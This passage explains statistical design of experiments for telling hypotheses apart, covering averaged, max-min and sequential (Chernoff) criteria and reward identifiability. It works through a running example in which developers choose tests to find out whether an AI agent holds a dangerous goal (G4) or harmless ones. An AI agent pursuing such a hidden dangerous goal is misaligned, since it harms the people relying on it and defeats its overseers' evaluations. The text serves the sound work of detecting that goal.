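The standard algorithm, which Atkinson and Fedorov published in 1975, couldn't find a design with a guaranteed efficiency of even 80%. At each step, it finds the test with the largest $\psi$, moves a small share of the budget there and shrinks all the other shares in proportion. Tests that looked good early on therefore stay in the design, and their shares shrink only slowly. In the polynomial example, the algorithm needed 12 steps to guarantee 92%, with runs spread over six settings where three are enough. The guarantee then fell again.

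With three or more comparisons, this becomes a serious problem. The six dose–response comparisons involve 15 refitted parameters, and the general theory allows an optimal design with up to 16 doses. The actual optimum has only four, so there are many more equations for the shares than shares to solve for, which makes the problem hard to solve numerically. Braess and Dette's algorithm, which needed nine steps here, first works out which doses belong in the design and then computes all their shares together.

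Computation is now much less of an obstacle. Dette, Melas and Guchenko add every local peak of $\psi$ at each step, recompute all the shares and drop the negligible ones. They needed four steps for the same problem. They then let the four parameters of the logistic curve vary over 81 combinations, each counted as a separate hypothesis, for a total of 246 comparisons. Their algorithm solved these problems in less than eight seconds, while Braess and Dette's failed. As the assumed uncertainty grew, the optimal design spread from four doses to six. A developer who is unsure how strongly each goal would affect an agent's behavior could likewise treat each possible strength as a separate hypothesis.

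The design was published without separate figures for the six comparisons, but they can be calculated from the formulas for the curves. The three comparisons with a refitted line account for about 82% of the score, and the comparison of the logistic curve with a refitted quadratic accounts for only 3%. Even so, the design gives this last comparison about two thirds of the largest T-value that any design could. Four well-spaced doses are useful for all six comparisons. Averaging does the most harm in cases like the running example, where each test is useful only for pairs that include one particular hypothesis.

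### Follow-up runs for a chemical reactor

Consonni and Deldossi (2014), in *Objective Bayesian Model Discrimination in Follow-up Experimental Designs*, tried an averaged criterion on real data. They consider experiments that vary several factors at once to find out which ones affect the result. Each possible set of active factors is a model, so five factors give 32 models. After a first round of runs, they compute each model's probability. They then choose the next runs to maximize the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences over all pairs of models, with each pair weighted by the product of its two models' probabilities.

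Consonni and Deldossi used a reactor experiment with results for all 32 combinations of five factors, but started with only eight of them. After these runs, the most probable model had no active factors, with a probability of 0.32, while the model with factors B, D and E had a probability of 0.10. They then chose the best set of four follow-up runs from 52,360 possible sets. With all twelve runs, the probability of the B, D and E model rose to 0.86, which agrees with an analysis of the complete data.

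The four chosen runs were all different because the criterion scores their results jointly. Each model's parameters are uncertain, so the first run's result makes a repeat partly predictable and therefore less informative. If each run had a single fixed score, the best choice would have been four copies of the highest-scoring run. Parameter uncertainty thus favors different runs, much as refitting does in T-optimality.

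Consonni and Deldossi obtained the figure of 0.86 by assuming that factors interact at most in pairs. When they also allowed three-way interactions, twelve runs left the probabilities split between no active factors (0.27), B, D and E (0.21), and B and D (0.20). They didn't compare their four runs with four chosen at random, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the criterion and how much from having 50% more data.

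### Scoring a test by its best-separated pair

Some chemical engineers use the opposite of an average and score a test by the one pair it separates best. Guido Buzzi-Ferraris and Pio Forzatti proposed this in 1983, although descriptions of their method for more than two models differ. Olofsson and colleagues write it as a sum over all pairs. According to Schwaab and colleagues, Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti did begin with a ratio covering all the models, but saw that it can select an experiment in which the models don't differ very much. They therefore preferred to work with pairs, using

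$$D_{ij}(t) = \frac{\bigl(m_i(t)-m_j(t)\bigr)^2}{2\sigma^2+s_i^2+s_j^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $s_i^2$ and $s_j^2$ are the variances of the two predictions due to uncertain parameters. The next experiment is the one with the largest $D_{ij}$ for any pair. Afterwards, the experimenter discards every model that no longer fits the data and repeats the procedure with the rest. If the largest value is below 1, the differences are too small compared with the noise and the experiments stop.

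*An anticipatory approach to optimal experimental design for model discrimination* (Donckels, De Pauw and colleagues, 2009) describes both the best-pair rule and the sum over all pairs. The best-pair rule should eliminate the worst models faster, while the sum takes less computation but may select an experiment that separates no individual pair well.

The best-pair rule does surprisingly well in the running example. With exact predictions and a noise variance of 1, the largest value for any pair is 4.5 with test A, 2 with C and 0.02 with B. Suppose G1 is the true goal. The developers run A until they can discard G3, then run C until they can discard G4, and then stop, because G1 and G2 can't reach the threshold. They have ruled out the dangerous goal despite its low prior, without wasting the budget on telling apart two harmless goals that are nearly the same.

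This depends on some luck, because the rule doesn't account for harm. If the dangerous goal were the one that differed from G1 by only 0.2, the developers would stop without having tested for it. The threshold also depends on what counts as one experiment. A batch of 100 runs of B, averaged into a single score, has a value of 2 and easily passes the threshold. A version from 1990 adds a term that equals 1 when predictions are exact, so in the running example it would never stop the experiments. The rule also works only if the developers can discard hypotheses as they go. If they divide the budget in advance, maximizing the best pair's separation puts all of it on test A, as averaging does.

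### What the average rewards

Averaging is attractive because it measures an expected gain. Suppose the predictions are fixed, and $p_{ij}$ is the probability that $i$ is the true goal and $j$ is the goal someone would mistake it for. Then $nT_P/2$ is the expected number of nats that $n$ tests yield against that mistake. Two hypotheses with identical predictions add zero to every design's separation score, so they don't affect the choice. Their efficiency would be zero divided by zero, so an average of efficiencies has to leave the pair out. Averages are also convenient to optimize. When each rival has a unique best fit, the criterion changes smoothly with the shares, and $\psi$ shows directly which tests should get a larger share.

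An easily separated pair can dominate the average, because every nat counts equally even though about 20 nats for a pair would settle almost any practical question. In the thirty runs of test A, most of the 135 nats for each pair with G3 are useless, yet they outweigh everything test C could have contributed about G4. A geometric mean avoids this particular failure, since it is zero whenever any pair has zero separation. Weights known as least favorable weights can also make the design that maximizes the worst pair's separation optimal on average, but finding them requires solving the worst-pair problem first.

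## Maximizing the separation of the worst pair

In 1975, Atkinson and Fedorov also published a paper on experiments with several models. They again fixed one model $i$ as true, but now chose the design that makes its smallest T-value against any rival as large as possible:

$$\max_w \; \min_{j \ne i} \; T_{ij}(w) .$$

Under the max-min criterion, a design scores zero if it leaves even one rival indistinguishable from the true model, however well it separates the others. In the running example, averaging often favored putting the whole budget on test A. That design scores zero under max-min because G1 and G4 predict the same result in A.

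When nobody knows which model is true, the minimum can cover every ordered pair. This is the *max-min criterion*:

$$M(w) = \min_{i \ne j} T_{ij}(w) .$$

The two versions agree in the running example because the smallest separation always occurs in a pair that includes G1. In general, the second version is stricter because it also takes into account how well the design separates the rivals from one another.

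A third version replaces each T-value by its efficiency and maximizes

$$E(w) = \min_{i \ne j} \frac{T_{ij}(w)}{\max_v T_{ij}(v)} .$$

A pair with efficiency 0.5 needs twice as many tests as it would under its own best design. So $E$ measures how much a pair can lose by sharing the budget, while $M$ measures how much evidence the worst-separated pair gets.

The minimum can also be taken over different parameter values of one model. Dette, Melas and Shpilev (2013), in *Robust T-Optimal Discriminating Designs*, compare two saturating curves, one of which has an adjustable starting level. A design that was T-optimal for a starting level of −0.25 had an efficiency below 15% when the true level was −1, for a wide range of values of another parameter. They propose maximizing the smallest efficiency over all parameter values the experimenter considers plausible, which protects against a bad guess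 about the strength of an effect.

### Solving the running example

When the hypotheses have no adjustable parameters, finding the max-min design is a linear program, meaning that the objective and all the constraints are linear. Call the worst separation $z$ and choose the shares $w_t$ to

$$\text{maximize } z \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_t w_t\bigl(m_i(t)-m_j(t)\bigr)^2 \ge z \;\text{ for every pair}, \quad \sum_t w_t = 1, \quad w_t \ge 0 .$$

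The linear program has one constraint per pair, and standard software easily handles the thousands of pairs that a long list of hypotheses produces. At least one optimal design uses no more tests than there are *binding pairs*, the pairs whose separation equals the minimum. With adjustable parameters, every possible value of $\theta$ adds a constraint, so the problem is no longer a finite linear program.

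In the running example only the three pairs with G1 matter, so the task is to maximize the smallest of $9a$, $0.04b$ and $4c$. At the best design all three are equal. If one were larger than the others, moving a little of its test's budget to the other tests would raise the minimum. Setting them all equal to $z$ gives $a = z/9$, $b = z/0.04$ and $c = z/4$, and since the shares sum to one,

$$z\left(\tfrac{1}{9} + 25 + \tfrac{1}{4}\right) = 1, \qquad z = 0.0394 .$$

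The shares are 0.4% for A, 98.6% for B and 1.0% for C. The three pairs that include G1 are binding, and each of the other three has twice the minimum separation. Test B gets nearly all of the testing because G1 and G2 are so hard to tell apart. The next section examines this drawback.

With thirty tests, these shares come to 0.1 runs of A, 29.6 of B and 0.3 of C. Rounding to the nearest whole number would give all thirty runs to B, which would not separate G1 from G4 at all. The best plan in whole numbers is one run of A, 28 of B and one of C. It yields an average of 0.56 nats between G1 and G2 and 2 nats between G1 and G4. If G4 were true, overcoming the prior odds and making G4 as probable as G1 would take 6.4 nats, more than three times what this plan yields for that pair.

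The max-min efficiency design instead gives each test one third of the runs. The efficiencies for the pairs with G1 are $a$, $b$ and $c$, and no other pair has a lower efficiency than all three, so the smallest efficiency is largest when these three are equal. With thirty runs, this is the plan from the start of the example, with ten runs of each test. It separates G1 well from G3 and G4 but hardly at all from G2.

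### Why the worst pair determines the error rate

The minimum separation matters because, when the number of tests $n$ is large, the worst pair accounts for almost all the mistakes in choosing a hypothesis. Suppose the experimenter runs $n$ tests and then picks the hypothesis that makes the results most probable. For a single pair with separation $\Delta$ and normal noise, the probability of picking the wrong one shrinks roughly like $e^{-n\Delta/8}$. With several pairs, the error therefore shrinks most slowly for the pair with the smallest separation.

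Nitinawarat, Atia and Veeravalli (2012) prove in *Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing* that, for general distributions and a large number of tests, the best plan fixed in advance maximizes the minimum Chernoff information over all pairs of hypotheses. The Chernoff information of a pair describes how quickly the error probability falls. With normal noise of variance 1, this minimum is $M(w)/8$, so the max-min design is optimal. They also note that the same rate applies to the average error probability under any prior that gives every hypothesis a positive probability.

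This argument applies when the experimenter can run enough tests to separate every pair. In the running example, the error rate falls by a factor of $e$ only about every 200 tests, so thirty tests are far too few. Every wrong answer also counts equally in this argument, so mistaking G1 for its harmless variant G2 is treated as being as bad as mistaking the dangerous G4 for G1.

### Finding weights that agree with the minimum

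Tommasi, Rodríguez-Díaz and López-Fidalgo (2023), in *An equivalence theorem for design optimality with respect to a multi-objective criterion*, prove that a design $w^*$ maximizes the smallest efficiency if and only if there are nonnegative weights $\pi_{ij}$ on its binding pairs, summing to one, for which $w^*$ also maximizes the weighted average efficiency. These are called the *least favorable weights*.

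One direction of the proof is short. Suppose $w^*$ is best on average for such weights, and compare it with any other design $w$. A minimum can't exceed an average, so

$$E(w) \;\le\; \sum \pi_{ij}\,\mathrm{Eff}_{ij}(w) \;\le\; \sum \pi_{ij}\,\mathrm{Eff}_{ij}(w^*) \;=\; E(w^*) .$$

The last step holds because all the weight is on pairs whose efficiency equals the minimum. Conversely, such weights always exist at the optimum. *Construction Of Maxi-Min Efficiency Designs* (2023) sketches the proof, which exchanges the order of a minimum and a maximum.

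The same exchange applies to a game in which an experimenter chooses a test and an opponent chooses a pair of hypotheses. The experimenter wins the squared difference between the pair's predictions for that test. Both may choose at random. The experimenter's best probabilities are the max-min design, and the opponent's are the least favorable weights. If both play optimally, neither gains by learning the other's probabilities in advance.

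For raw separation in the running example, the opponent must make all three tests equally attractive. This requires $9\pi_{13} = 0.04\pi_{12} = 4\pi_{14}$, so 98.6% of the weight falls on G1–G2, 1.0% on G1–G4 and 0.4% on G1–G3. Every test, and every mixture of tests, then has an average score of 0.0394. The max-min design is optimal on average, as the theorem states, but so is putting everything on A, so an experimenter maximizing this average would have no reason to choose the max-min design. For efficiencies, the least favorable weights are one third for each pair with G1, which is why the average with those weights couldn't rank the designs in the previous section.

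The average criterion can do better when the rivals have adjustable parameters, as in Braess and Dette's polynomial example from the previous section. In that example, the max-min efficiency design puts 3/7 of the runs at the two ends and 4/7 at ±0.354, divided evenly between the two sides.

| What the design maximizes | Share at the ends | Other settings | Efficiency, quadratic against line | Efficiency, cubic against quadratic |
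|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average T-value | 50% | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Average efficiency | 38% | about ±0.43 | 62.5% | 93.75% |
| Smallest efficiency | 43% | about ±0.35 | 75% | 75% |

The max-min design raises the lower of the two efficiencies to 75%, from 62.5% under the design that maximizes their equally weighted average, while the average falls only from 78% to 75%. The least favorable weights are two thirds for the first comparison and one third for the second. With these weights, only the max-min design maximizes the weighted average, because moving runs away from it lets the refitted rivals fit better.

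### Checking a design found by computer

The minimum has kinks where the worst pair changes, so derivative methods that work for an average can fail. Tommasi points out that the theorem alone doesn't provide a quick check either, since the binding comparisons and their weights aren't known beforehand. Her algorithm tries a small group of comparisons, adjusts their weights until their efficiencies are equal, and checks whether any other comparison is worse. In an example with three logistic curves, equalizing the first two comparisons gave both an efficiency of 62.8% but left the third at 61.1%, so the search had to continue.

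For a design found by some other method, Tommasi and colleagues calculate the weights from the design. At the optimum, moving a little budget toward any test already in use must leave the weighted average unchanged to first order. They therefore choose the weights that minimize the sum of the squares of these rates of change. If the sum is zero apart from rounding, they finally check that no unused test would improve the average.

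Their first example shows why this is needed. They wanted good estimates of all four parameters of a curve used in biological assays, and found a design with two efficiencies of 47.8% and two higher ones. This design couldn't be optimal, although it looked balanced, because the smallest possible sum of squares was 3.5. The optimal design had three efficiencies of 49.7% and one of 59.6%, with a sum of 0.0007.

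### Four dose–response curves in toxicology

Their second example comes from *Optimal designs for discriminating between dose-response models in toxicology studies* (Dette, Pepelyshev and colleagues, 2010), which looked for a design that could identify the right curve among four. In the simplest curve, the response decays exponentially with the dose. A second curve adds an exponent that changes the shape of the decay, a third adds a lower limit on the response, and the fourth has both. Each of the four comparisons is between two curves that differ by one parameter, and a design's efficiency for a comparison depends on how precisely it estimates that parameter. Tommasi notes that maximizing this precision is equivalent to T-optimality when the models differ by only one parameter.

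With doses scaled from 0 to 1 and a decay rate of 3, the max-min efficiency design puts 14.1% of the observations at dose 0, 23.3% at 0.105, 19.9% at 0.44 and 42.7% at 1. Tommasi and colleagues calculated these percentages and confirmed that the design is optimal.

| Simpler curve | Feature added by the rival | Efficiency | Least favorable weight |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Plain decay | Exponent | 0.705 | 0 |
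| Plain decay | Floor | 0.682 | 0.574 |
| Decay with exponent | Floor | 0.871 | 0 |
| Decay with floor | Exponent | 0.682 | 0.426 |

(The original paper gives the last two efficiencies in the opposite order, but a recalculation from the curves supports the order shown here.) Two comparisons are binding and receive substantial weight. The other two have zero weight but higher efficiencies, so zero weight doesn't mean that the design performs poorly on that comparison.

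Each comparison needs at most about 1.5 times as many observations as under its own best design. This is a much better compromise than in the running example, where sharing the budget triples the number of tests that each pair with G1 needs. Every dose here helps with several comparisons at once, as with the four dose–response curves in the previous section.

Dette and colleagues also simulated a version of the study with 60 rats. An existing design used ten doses with six rats each, while their max-min design used four doses with 7, 12, 13 and 28 rats. In one setting, the max-min design reduced the variance of the estimated floor from 5.53 to 2.02 in their normalized units, but reduced the variance of the estimated exponent only from 62.7 to 58.9. In another setting, the exponent's variance was nearly the same under both designs. The max-min design was therefore about as precise or better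 with fewer than half as many doses, though the size of the improvement depended on the parameter.

### Chernoff's rule for choosing tests one at a time

The designs so far fix the whole plan in advance. In 1959, Herman Chernoff proposed a rule that updates the plan after each result. At any moment the experimenter asks only how to separate the currently best hypothesis from its rivals. Chernoff considered two groups of hypotheses, and a later dissertation by Bessler extended the rule to any number of hypotheses. Nitinawarat and colleagues describe the extended rule as follows:

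1. Find the hypothesis $i$ that makes the results so far most probable.
2. Find the design that maximizes the smallest expected number of nats per test in favor of $i$ against any rival, assuming that $i$ is true.
3. Draw the next test at random, using the shares in that design as probabilities.
4. Stop when hypothesis $i$ is ahead of its closest rival by $\ln(1/c)$ nats, where $c$ is a small number chosen in advance. Otherwise return to the first step.

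Step 2 is Atkinson and Fedorov's version of max-min, with the leading hypothesis taken as true and separation measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The game is the same as before, except that the opponent can only choose a rival to the leader. With normal noise, the expected number of nats is half the separation, so the designs for the running example are easy to find. The last column shows the 6.9 nats required when $c = 0.001$ divided by the smallest expected number of nats per test.

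| Leading hypothesis | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Smallest expected nats per test | Approximate tests to stop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| G1 | 0.4% | 98.6% | 1.0% | 0.0197 | 350 |
| G2 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0.02 | 345 |
| G3 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 2 |
| G4 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 2 | 4 |

If the agent has the dangerous goal and G4 is in the lead, a few runs of C are enough to determine which goal it has. But if G1 leads from the start, the first run of C comes on average around the hundredth test. The delay occurs because G1 and G2 are so hard to separate that almost all the tests are used on that pair. G4's low prior doesn't contribute to the delay, since the rule doesn't use prior probabilities.

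Chernoff's rule is *asymptotically optimal*. As $c$ approaches zero, the expected number of tests when hypothesis $i$ is true approaches

$$\frac{\ln(1/\text{error probability})}{\max_q \min_{j \ne i} \sum_t q_t D_{ij}(t)} ,$$

where $D_{ij}(t)$ is the expected number of nats from one run of test $t$ and $q$ is the design. No other procedure can do better than this in the limit, whichever hypothesis is true. The proof assumes a fixed, finite set of hypotheses and tests, and results that depend only on the current test and the true hypothesis. It also requires the log of the likelihood ratio to have a finite variance.

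The original proof also required every test to separate every pair at least slightly. The running example violates this condition, since each test leaves three pairs with identical predictions. Nitinawarat and colleagues remove the condition by occasionally choosing a test uniformly at random, whichever hypothesis is leading. In *Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Naghshvar and Javidi (2013) solve the problem by having the experimenter first use tests that together can distinguish all pairs, then concentrate on the leader only once it is probable enough. This also makes the experimenter less likely to use many tests on a hypothesis that leads by luck.

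Optimality in the limit is a poor guide to performance in short experiments. In the three-coin simulation described earlier, for example, Chernoff's procedure needed more flips on average than the Box–Hill rule. Balsubramani (2026) ran Chernoff's rule on items from a national science assessment in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*. The measured number of tests was much closer to a bound based on the rule's own error rates than to the classical limit, probably because the rule keeps testing until its error rate is lower than required.

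The limit also holds the number of hypotheses fixed while the required accuracy grows. Naghshvar and Javidi call this one of the main drawbacks of Chernoff's approach, since the difficulty may be a long list of hypotheses rather than the need for extreme certainty about a few. They propose a second two-phase procedure whose expected loss, under a technical condition, grows at the slowest possible rate in both the number of hypotheses and the penalty for a wrong answer. In a search among many locations with noise that doesn't depend on the size of the search, this procedure achieves the best possible speed and reliability together.

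Choosing tests adaptively can help even if their number is fixed. In an example from Nitinawarat and colleagues, an event has happened at one of three locations, and each test checks one location. If each reading is wrong 10% of the time, the error probability after $n$ tests falls like $e^{-0.34n}$ under the best fixed plan, and at least as fast as $e^{-0.45n}$ if the experimenter always checks the most likely location. When $n$ is large, the adaptive plan needs about a quarter fewer tests for the same reliability. The running example has a similar structure, since each of its tests also isolates one hypothesis.

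### How the choice of hypotheses affects the design

The best argument for max-min is that its optimum gives every pair of listed hypotheses a positive separation, even if one of them is very improbable, as long as some test separates each pair. The developers also don't need to agree on priors or weights, which is useful for a hypothesis like G4, whose probability of 0.001 is hard to defend as a precise number. The guarantee can still be weak in practice, as the single run of C in the thirty-test plan shows, and it doesn't cover goals that nobody has listed.

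A drawback of the max-min design is that it depends heavily on which hypotheses are on the list. If the developers remove the harmless variant G2, the design puts 31% of the budget on A and 69% on C, with a worst separation of 2.77. Putting G2 back changes nothing about the dangerous goal, but it cuts C's share from 69% to 1% and makes the worst separation 70 times smaller.

Near-duplicates among the rivals have a similar effect. Suppose someone adds a second version of G3 that predicts 3.1 in test A instead of 3. The two versions have a separation of only $0.01a$, so the max-min design now gives 80% of the budget to A, 20% to B and 0.2% to C. Most of the tests go to distinguishing two harmless proxies, even though the agent may have neither. An exact duplicate is even worse, because its pair has zero separation under every design, so all designs tie.

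Atkinson and Fedorov's original version handles this case well. It fixes G1 as true and never compares the two versions of G3 with each other, so the design does not change. However, it does not protect against near-duplicates of G1, such as G2.

Adding the second version of G3 also leaves the allocation under max-min efficiency unchanged, because test A is the best test for that pair and already gets a third of the budget. The allocation does change when each new variant needs its own test. If the developers listed ten more harmless variants of G1, each distinguishable from G1 only by its own test, thirteen tests would share the budget equally. Test C, which tests for the dangerous goal, would then get one thirteenth of the budget instead of one third.

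## When two hypotheses are almost impossible to tell apart

The max-min design for the running example gives test B 98.6% of the budget, although B only separates the harmless variant G2 from the other goals. Raw max-min concentrates the budget this way whenever one pair is far harder to separate than the rest and needs its own test, so the problem isn't specific to the example's made-up numbers.

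### Why the hardest pair takes the budget

Let $s$ be the largest separation that any design could give the hardest pair. The max-min value is the smallest separation of any pair, so it can't exceed $s$, however the experimenter divides the budget. Now suppose that some design $v$ gives every other pair a separation of at least $m$, where $m$ is larger than $s$. Spending a share $s/m$ of the budget on $v$ brings all those pairs up to $s$, and the rest can go to the test that best separates the hardest pair. This mixture has a worst separation of at least $s(1-s/m)$, so the max-min value $M^*$ satisfies

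$$s\left(1-\frac{s}{m}\right) \;\le\; M^* \;\le\; s .$$

No single test separates the hardest pair by more than $s$. A max-min design must therefore allocate at least a share $1-s/m$ of its budget to tests that separate this pair, and that share tends to one as $s$ falls to zero. In the running example, $s$ is 0.04 and $m$ is 2.77, so at least 98.6% of the budget goes to B.

The table shows what happens when G2's predicted score in test B moves closer to G1's. The last column gives the number of tests needed for an expected 4.6 nats of evidence against each rival of G1, enough to turn even odds into 100 to 1.

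| G2's predicted score in B | Best separation $s$ | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Tests for 100 to 1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 4 | 18.2% | 40.9% | 40.9% | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 8.2% | 73.5% | 18.4% | 13 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.5% | 91.7% | 5.7% | 40 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.4% | 98.6% | 1.0% | 234 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1% | 99.6% | 0.2% | 924 |

With the original value of 0.2, a budget of 50 tests gives B about 49 runs, C half a run and A a fifth of a run. Of the 234 tests in the last column, about 230 are runs of B. Even with that many runs, there is a 6% chance that the evidence favors G2 when G1 is true, because the result varies a lot around its average.

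If G2 predicted exactly 0 in test B, all designs would tie on the criterion, as they do whenever two hypotheses are exact duplicates. Software would then return whichever design it reached first, which might use only test B.

Concentrating on the hardest pair does little harm if the tests that separate it also separate the other pairs, as in the dose–response studies, but B does not help separate G1 from G3 or G4.

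### Which criteria stall

Chernoff's rule stalls in the same way as raw max-min while G1 or G2 is the leading hypothesis. If the two goals made identical predictions, no test result could favor one over the other, so the rule would never stop. Choosing tests to distinguish only among a candidate set of still-plausible goals wouldn't help either, since G1 and G2 would both stay in the set.

Max-min efficiency limits how much the other pairs lose, since test B's share stays at one third whether G2 predicts 0.2 or 0.002 in it. Without B, tests A and C would each get half, so including B reduces the number of tests for G1–G3 and for G1–G4 by a third. As with an average of efficiencies, the developers have to leave out any pair with identical predictions.

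A fixed average of separations puts none of the budget on telling the pair apart, because test B's score falls in proportion to $s$. This is convenient if G2 is harmless, but the same thing would happen if G2 were dangerous. The average of efficiencies weighted by the priors is an exception, and as shown earlier it puts the whole budget on B.

A criterion that averages using current probabilities can turn to the hard pair later. Suppose G1 is true and each run yields its average evidence. The Box–Hill criterion first selects two runs of A, which nearly rule out G3. The value of A then falls to 0.0001, while B has 0.0089 and C has 0.0044. The criterion selects about 46 runs of B before the value of C exceeds that of B, so a plan of thirty tests never runs C.

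### Equivalent goals and missing tests

The right response to a small separation depends on why it is small. Two goals may lead to the same behavior everywhere, or they may lead to different behavior only in situations the tests leave out. Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish these cases in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its behavior, usually assuming that the agent behaves optimally.

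Amin and Singh call two reward functions *behaviorally equivalent* if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states. When rewards depend only on the state, multiplying them all by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change which policies are optimal. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. No experiment can tell equivalent rewards apart, and there is no need to, because the same policies are optimal for both.

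More differences disappear when rewards can also depend on the agent's moves. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) discusses a known example, potential shaping. It gives each state $x$ a number $\Phi(x)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(x') - \Phi(x)$ to the reward for moving from $x$ to $x'$, where $\gamma$ is the rate at which the agent discounts later rewards. Over a whole route these additions cancel except for $-\Phi$ of the starting state, which is the same for every route. An agent that also earns points for approaching the coin, and loses them for retreating, can therefore have the same best routes as one that earns points only for the coin.

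Other ambiguities come from the choice of environment. In one of Amin and Singh's mazes, an agent always takes the shortest path to a location x. It might value only x, or it might also value a location y to a lesser degree and pass through it when doing so adds no steps. The experimenter can tell which by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, it values y, and the distances give a rough estimate of how much.

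For an experimenter who can build any environment, Amin and Singh give a procedure that recovers the reward function up to equivalence:

1. Let the agent choose between pairs of states, with many pairs in the same environment. Each round halves the number of states that could be the best one. Do the same to find the worst.
2. In every other state, let the agent choose between staying there for good and a gamble that leads to the best or the worst state.
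3. Change the odds of each gamble by binary search until the agent is nearly indifferent. Those odds give the state's reward on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of $d/\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon$ the largest acceptable error. About twenty would be enough for 100 states and an error of 0.01. The procedure doesn't work for an agent that values all states equally, since any behavior is optimal for such an agent.

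Real experimenters have fewer options. Amin and Singh simulated an experimenter who could only place walls in a 10-by-10 grid, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The best method that used a single maze misjudged the reward of some square by more than 5. After 25 mazes, the error was 0.27 when the experimenter picked each maze to rule out as many reward functions as possible, and 0.97 for the better of two random methods. The random methods had also nearly stopped improving, perhaps because typical mazes provided no more information. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to resolve the ambiguity, with the aim of generalizing to new tasks.

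These results assume that the agent is optimal and that the experimenter can see its whole policy. A tiny difference in reward is then enough to reverse the agent's choice completely, and halving $\varepsilon$ requires about one more environment. When scores are noisy, halving the difference between two predictions quadruples the number of runs needed to tell them apart.

This is a strong reason to look for a better test before repeating a poor one. If the developers could redesign B so that G1 and G2 differed by 2 instead of 0.2, they would need about 2.3 runs for 100 to 1 instead of 230. When no such test exists, what matters is whether the two goals would lead to different results after deployment. Skalse and colleagues give an exact condition. Let $f(R)$ be everything the data could reveal about a reward function $R$, and let $g(R)$ be the result that matters in use, such as the policy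 someone will deploy. The ambiguity is harmless if, for all reward functions,

$$f(R_1)=f(R_2) \quad\Rightarrow\quad g(R_1)=g(R_2) .$$

G1 and G2 are a slightly different case, because they do behave differently in test B. The developers just have no reason to care.

### Thresholds and stopping rules

The simplest remedy is to set an *indifference threshold*, leave out every pair whose difference is below it, and maximize the smallest separation among the remaining pairs. Amin and Singh's $\varepsilon$ can serve as this threshold, since it lets the experimenter stop once the estimated rewards are close enough.

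A threshold applies to pairs, so it doesn't sort the hypotheses into groups. Suppose eleven variants of G1 each predict 0.2 more than the one before. Neighbors may be too similar to matter, but the first and last differ by 2. Leaving out the neighboring pairs keeps the comparison between the first and last, whereas merging neighbors one after another would put all eleven in one group.

The developers can also derive a threshold from their budget. If they have thirty tests and want 4.6 nats, they can't reach that total for any pair whose best separation is below 0.31, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.55 in one test. But this threshold only identifies the pairs that they can't tell apart within the budget, and some of those may matter a great deal.

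Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti's stopping rule similarly ends the experiments when no pair of hypotheses has a value much above 1. With exact predictions and a noise variance of 1, this threshold corresponds to about one expected nat per experiment.

Since the result depends on what counts as one experiment, it is sensible to treat the whole remaining budget as one batch. Thirty runs of B have a value of 0.6, so the developers should stop trying to separate G1 from G2. They could continue if they had several hundred tests left.

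### Merging goals that call for the same decision

The developers can also group the hypotheses by what they would do about each. Golovin, Krause and Ray developed a method for this, called equivalence class edge cutting, in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010). In its basic form every hypothesis predicts one definite result in each test, and the method works as follows:

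1. Sort the hypotheses into classes so that all members of a class call for the same decision.
2. Draw an edge between every two hypotheses in different classes, and give it a weight equal to the product of their probabilities.
3. For each test, work out the expected weight of the edges it would cut. A result rules out every hypothesis that predicted something else, and it cuts an edge if it rules out the hypothesis at either end.
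4. Run the test that cuts the most expected weight per unit of cost.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until all the remaining hypotheses are in one class.

The weights are the same products of probabilities as in the Box–Hill criterion, but pairs of hypotheses in the same class don't count. To see the effect, suppose the three tests in the running example had no noise, so that test A showed for certain whether G3 was true, test B whether G2 was true, and test C whether G4 was true.

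| Test | Expected share of edge weight cut, every goal in its own class | Expected share cut, harmless goals in one class |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 40% | 19% |
| B | 84% | 51% |
| C | 0.5% | 100% |

If every goal is in its own class, the method starts with test B, because G1 and G2 have the highest probabilities. If G1, G2 and G3 share a class, it starts with test C and can stop after that. G4's low probability doesn't matter here because every remaining edge leads to G4.

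Golovin and colleagues prove that the method's expected cost is at most $2\ln(1/p_{\min})+1$ times the best adaptive plan's, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest prior probability of any hypothesis. With G4's prior at 0.001, the factor is 14.8. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that the expected weight a given test would cut never rises as results come in. It also requires a finite list of hypotheses and tests with known priors and predictions.

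Other common methods have no such guarantee when the hypotheses form classes. Golovin and colleagues consider $n$ equally probable hypotheses and $n$ tests, each of which checks for one hypothesis. One hypothesis forms the first class and the rest form the second. A single test can determine which class is correct, but a binary search that chooses tests to eliminate as much probability as possible may need $n/2$ tests on average. Choosing each test for the information it gives about the classes can also perform very poorly, because some tests are useful only in combination.

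When test results are noisy, Golovin and colleagues treat every possible pattern of results as a separate case and group the patterns by which decision would have the lowest expected loss. The aim is then to reach the decision the developers would make if they had run every test. The guarantee still holds, but it is weaker because $p_{\min}$ is now the probability of the least likely combination of hypothesis and noise. With twenty yes-or-no runs that are each wrong 10% of the time, the factor in the guarantee exceeds 90.

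*Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) notes that when tests are noisy, even running all of them can't cut all the edges or bring the probability of error to zero. A practical plan therefore has to accept some probability of error.

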